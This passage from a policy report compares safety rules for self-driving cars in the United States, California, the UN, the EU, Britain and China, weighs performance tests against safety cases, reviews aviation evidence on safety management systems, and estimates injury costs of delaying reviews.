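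|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | Make developers submit a safety self-assessment before they test on public roads, and evaluate whether their safeguards are adequate | Self-assessments remain voluntary |
| Arizona | Require an application with a plan for crashes and inattentive operators, and have experts review it before granting a permit | A 2021 state law relies mainly on companies' own written statements |
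| American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators | Tell the states about the crash and encourage them to require the same | The association's 2020 guidelines recommend permits, but states can ignore them |
| Uber | Complete a safety management system | Uber sold the group before the system was due |

Since 2021, NHTSA has instead ordered companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving. According to its *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026), the agency received 517 reports of crashes involving automated driving systems between June and the end of 2025. Its follow-up with companies between June 2025 and July 2026 contributed to seven investigations and prompted seven recalls, a total that includes driver-assistance systems.

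These reports help the agency find defects, but only after a crash. Companies don't have to report a car that drives past a school bus without hitting anyone.

### American rules

Sidley's *NHTSA Announces a Host of Actions on Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that most robotaxis now on American roads need no exemption because they meet the federal vehicle standards, and that carmakers certify their own cars to those standards. No federal rule requires robotaxi developers to carry out a hazard analysis, run a safety management system or write a safety case.

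A developer whose car doesn't meet the standards, for example because it has no mirrors, can apply for an exemption covering up to 2,500 vehicles a year. In July 2026, NHTSA (2026) exempted Zoox's robotaxi from parts of eight standards for two years. A condition of the exemption lets the agency revise the car's operating limits as the software develops.

NHTSA's *Interim Part 555 Guidance and Enhanced Application Instructions* suggests that applicants describe their safety case and safety management system. It lists UL 4600, ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and MIL-STD-882E, which descends from the military standard of 1969, as possible references. None of this is compulsory. Somewhat oddly, a company has to expect questions about its safety case if it removes a car's mirrors, but not if it runs the same software in a car that has them.

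NHTSA considered going further in January 2025, when it proposed a voluntary programme whose applicants would need independent assessments of their safety processes, including their safety cases (NHTSA, 2025). The programme is not among the five activities that the agency listed in July 2026 as its work since April 2025. The national strategy of September 2026 creates no binding duties either, according to *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles* (Fischer, 2026). New voluntary guidance will cover safety management systems, and NHTSA's *Updating and Expanding Guidance on Safe Development and Deployment* gives the public a year to comment.

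The agency can still act on hazards through its power over defects. In July 2026 its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, warned developers about cars that interfere with emergency crews. He used a term from ISO 21448, "functional insufficiency", to describe the inability to detect and respond to emergency scenes.

Congress could create the missing duties. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 would be the first federal statute devoted to the safety of autonomous vehicles, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The bill includes a safety case that the manufacturer prepares. A House panel advanced it by 12 votes to 11 in February. But the bill would also limit what states and cities can regulate, and Smart Cities Dive (2026) reported that Debbie Dingell, its Democratic co-sponsor, withdrew her support and voted no.

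The House's large transport bill requires a safety case for automated trucks but leaves out the SELF DRIVE Act, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update* (2026). A House committee approved the transport bill by 62 votes to 2 in May (Holland & Knight, 2026). Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by early January 2027 lapses.

The administration also supports mandatory safety management systems. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy called for them and for national data sharing in a letter quoted by Holland & Knight (2026). In the same letter, he asked for a pilot programme that would override state laws. That could weaken the strongest American check before release, California's permits, which the state can refuse or suspend.

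### Rules elsewhere

Most other large car markets use type approval, in which a government authority examines a vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. The new United Nations rules fit that system. They require manufacturers to have an audited safety management system (UN News, 2026) and their cars to perform at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver" (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, 2026). Manufacturers must also keep monitoring their cars after release.

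The rules come in two versions because countries belong to two treaties. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that recognise each other's type approvals. United Nations (2026) notified those countries of the text on 28 July 2026, and the regulation will take effect six months later unless more than a fifth of them object. The parallel Global Technical Regulation also covers the United States and China, which both voted for it. Each country that voted for it must put it through its own rule-making process and could still decide against it.

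| Jurisdiction | Safety work required | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States, federal | No hazard analysis, safety management system or safety case, though NHTSA suggests the last two to exemption applicants | In force, with performance tests in preparation |
| California | Safety case, test miles and permits | Rules adopted in 2026 |
| UN Regulation 185 | Audited safety management system, safety case and monitoring after release | Due to take effect in January 2027 |
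| European Union | Hazard analysis and an audited safety management system | In force since 2022, at first only for small production runs |
| Britain | The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires driving as safe as that of careful and competent human drivers, and leaves the detailed duties to regulations | Full scheme planned for the second half of 2027 |
| China | Companies in a national pilot must have processes for functional safety and for hazards without a malfunction | Pilot running since 2023, with a mandatory national standard in preparation |

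In the European Union, UN regulations can become either requirements or alternatives to EU rules (European Commission, 2025). A company that sells there may therefore be able to choose between UN and EU rules, but both include an outside review of its safety management.

Unlike other laws, Britain's Act also makes it a crime for a company to withhold or falsify certain safety information, and it creates inspectors who investigate incidents to learn from them, without assigning blame. Aviation investigators work similarly, and this approach could reduce the secrecy that interviewees in the industry described.

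### A test or an argument?

NHTSA is working on a different kind of rule. By law, a federal vehicle standard must be objective and include tests that manufacturers can use to check that they comply. Morrison told Bloomberg that a manufacturer should "know with certainty" whether its vehicle passes, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). The agency wants to finish the rule before the presidential term ends in January 2029. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* announced a three-year, $5 million consortium to gather data for the tests.

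Such a test treats every company the same, and nobody can pass it with good paperwork. But like any benchmark, it can lead developers to prepare only for what it measures. If the test uses a child-sized dummy stepping out from behind a van at 20 metres, developers will make sure that their cars stop for that dummy at that distance. They may not learn whether the cars would stop for a wheelchair user at 12 metres, or whether a car that stops correctly would then move off again when it shouldn't.

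The UN approach has the opposite weakness. According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), it relies on safety assurance and has no explicit performance metrics. A good auditor can ask about hazards that no test covers. But two auditors may reach different conclusions about the same car, and a company with skilled writers has an advantage. American courts might also find it hard to treat a well-argued document as an objective standard.

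Regulators could use both a fixed test, to keep out cars that fail at basic tasks, and a safety case, to deal with what the test leaves out. To limit box-ticking, an auditor could pick ten hazards from the company's log and trace each one to a design change, a test result and road data. A company that had only filled in the forms would struggle to produce all three.

### Do such duties reduce harm?

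The most encouraging evidence comes from aviation. From the late 1990s, American airlines, manufacturers, unions and the FAA pooled their safety data in the Commercial Aviation Safety Team and agreed on improvements. The team reports that the risk of death on US commercial flights fell by 83 percent between 1998 and 2008. Newer aircraft and better cockpit warnings arrived over the same years, so it is unclear how much of the fall came from sharing data.

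It is also weak evidence for making safety management systems a legal requirement, because most American airlines did not have to run one until 2018, long after most of that improvement. They did have a strict regulator, independent crash investigators and protection for people who reported mistakes.

Matthew Thomas reviewed the wider research for the Australian Transport Safety Bureau in *A Systematic Review of the Effectiveness of Safety Management Systems* (2012) and found few good studies. Some found lower accident rates in organisations with certified systems, but researchers did not agree on which parts of the system were responsible. Companies that already care about safety may be more likely to adopt such systems, and they would probably have fewer accidents anyway.

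A safety management system can achieve little without authority behind it, as Boeing's case shows. Cruise had such a system, and Boeing had a voluntary one when a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in January 2024. The following month, experts convened by the FAA at the direction of Congress reported a disconnect between Boeing's senior managers and other employees on safety culture. They also found that some employees doubted they could report problems without retaliation.

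The evidence for confidential reporting and shared data is reasonable, and the evidence for legally requiring a safety management system is weaker. The evidence for and against safety cases is mostly individual disasters and expert opinion. Nobody has yet compared self-driving developers that had these duties with similar ones that didn't. Researchers may be able to make that comparison between Europe and the United States over the next few years, if regulators in both places publish injury rates and mileage in the same form.

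### The cost of delay

Safety reviews take time, and if self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, the delay can cause injuries. The number of injuries depends on what the review postpones.

Suppose a review delays a software update by four weeks, and the update would have cut injury crashes by 10 percent. Waymo's cars have about 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. For a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week, the delay would cause:

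4 × 4 × 0.67 × 0.10 ≈ 1.1, or about one extra injury crash

The review is worth the delay if it prevents more than about one injury crash per update on average, assuming the crashes are equally severe. Reviewing a change to how the cars predict other people's behaviour could easily prevent that many, but reviewing a minor correction may not, so a company could reasonably review minor corrections less thoroughly.

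Delaying a launch in a new city can do far more harm. Human drivers have about 3.1 more injury crashes per million miles than Waymo's cars in the same areas. If the cars would replace a million miles of human driving a week in the new city and be just as safe there, a ten-week delay would mean about 31 additional injury crashes.

When a company expands to a new city, the review has to establish whether the cars will be just as safe there, especially if the new city has snow and the old ones didn't. Regulators can reduce the burden by approving a small service first and expanding it as the results come in. Zoox's exemption allows this, because NHTSA can widen the operating limits without restarting the application. It can also tighten them if the cars do something the safety case ruled out.
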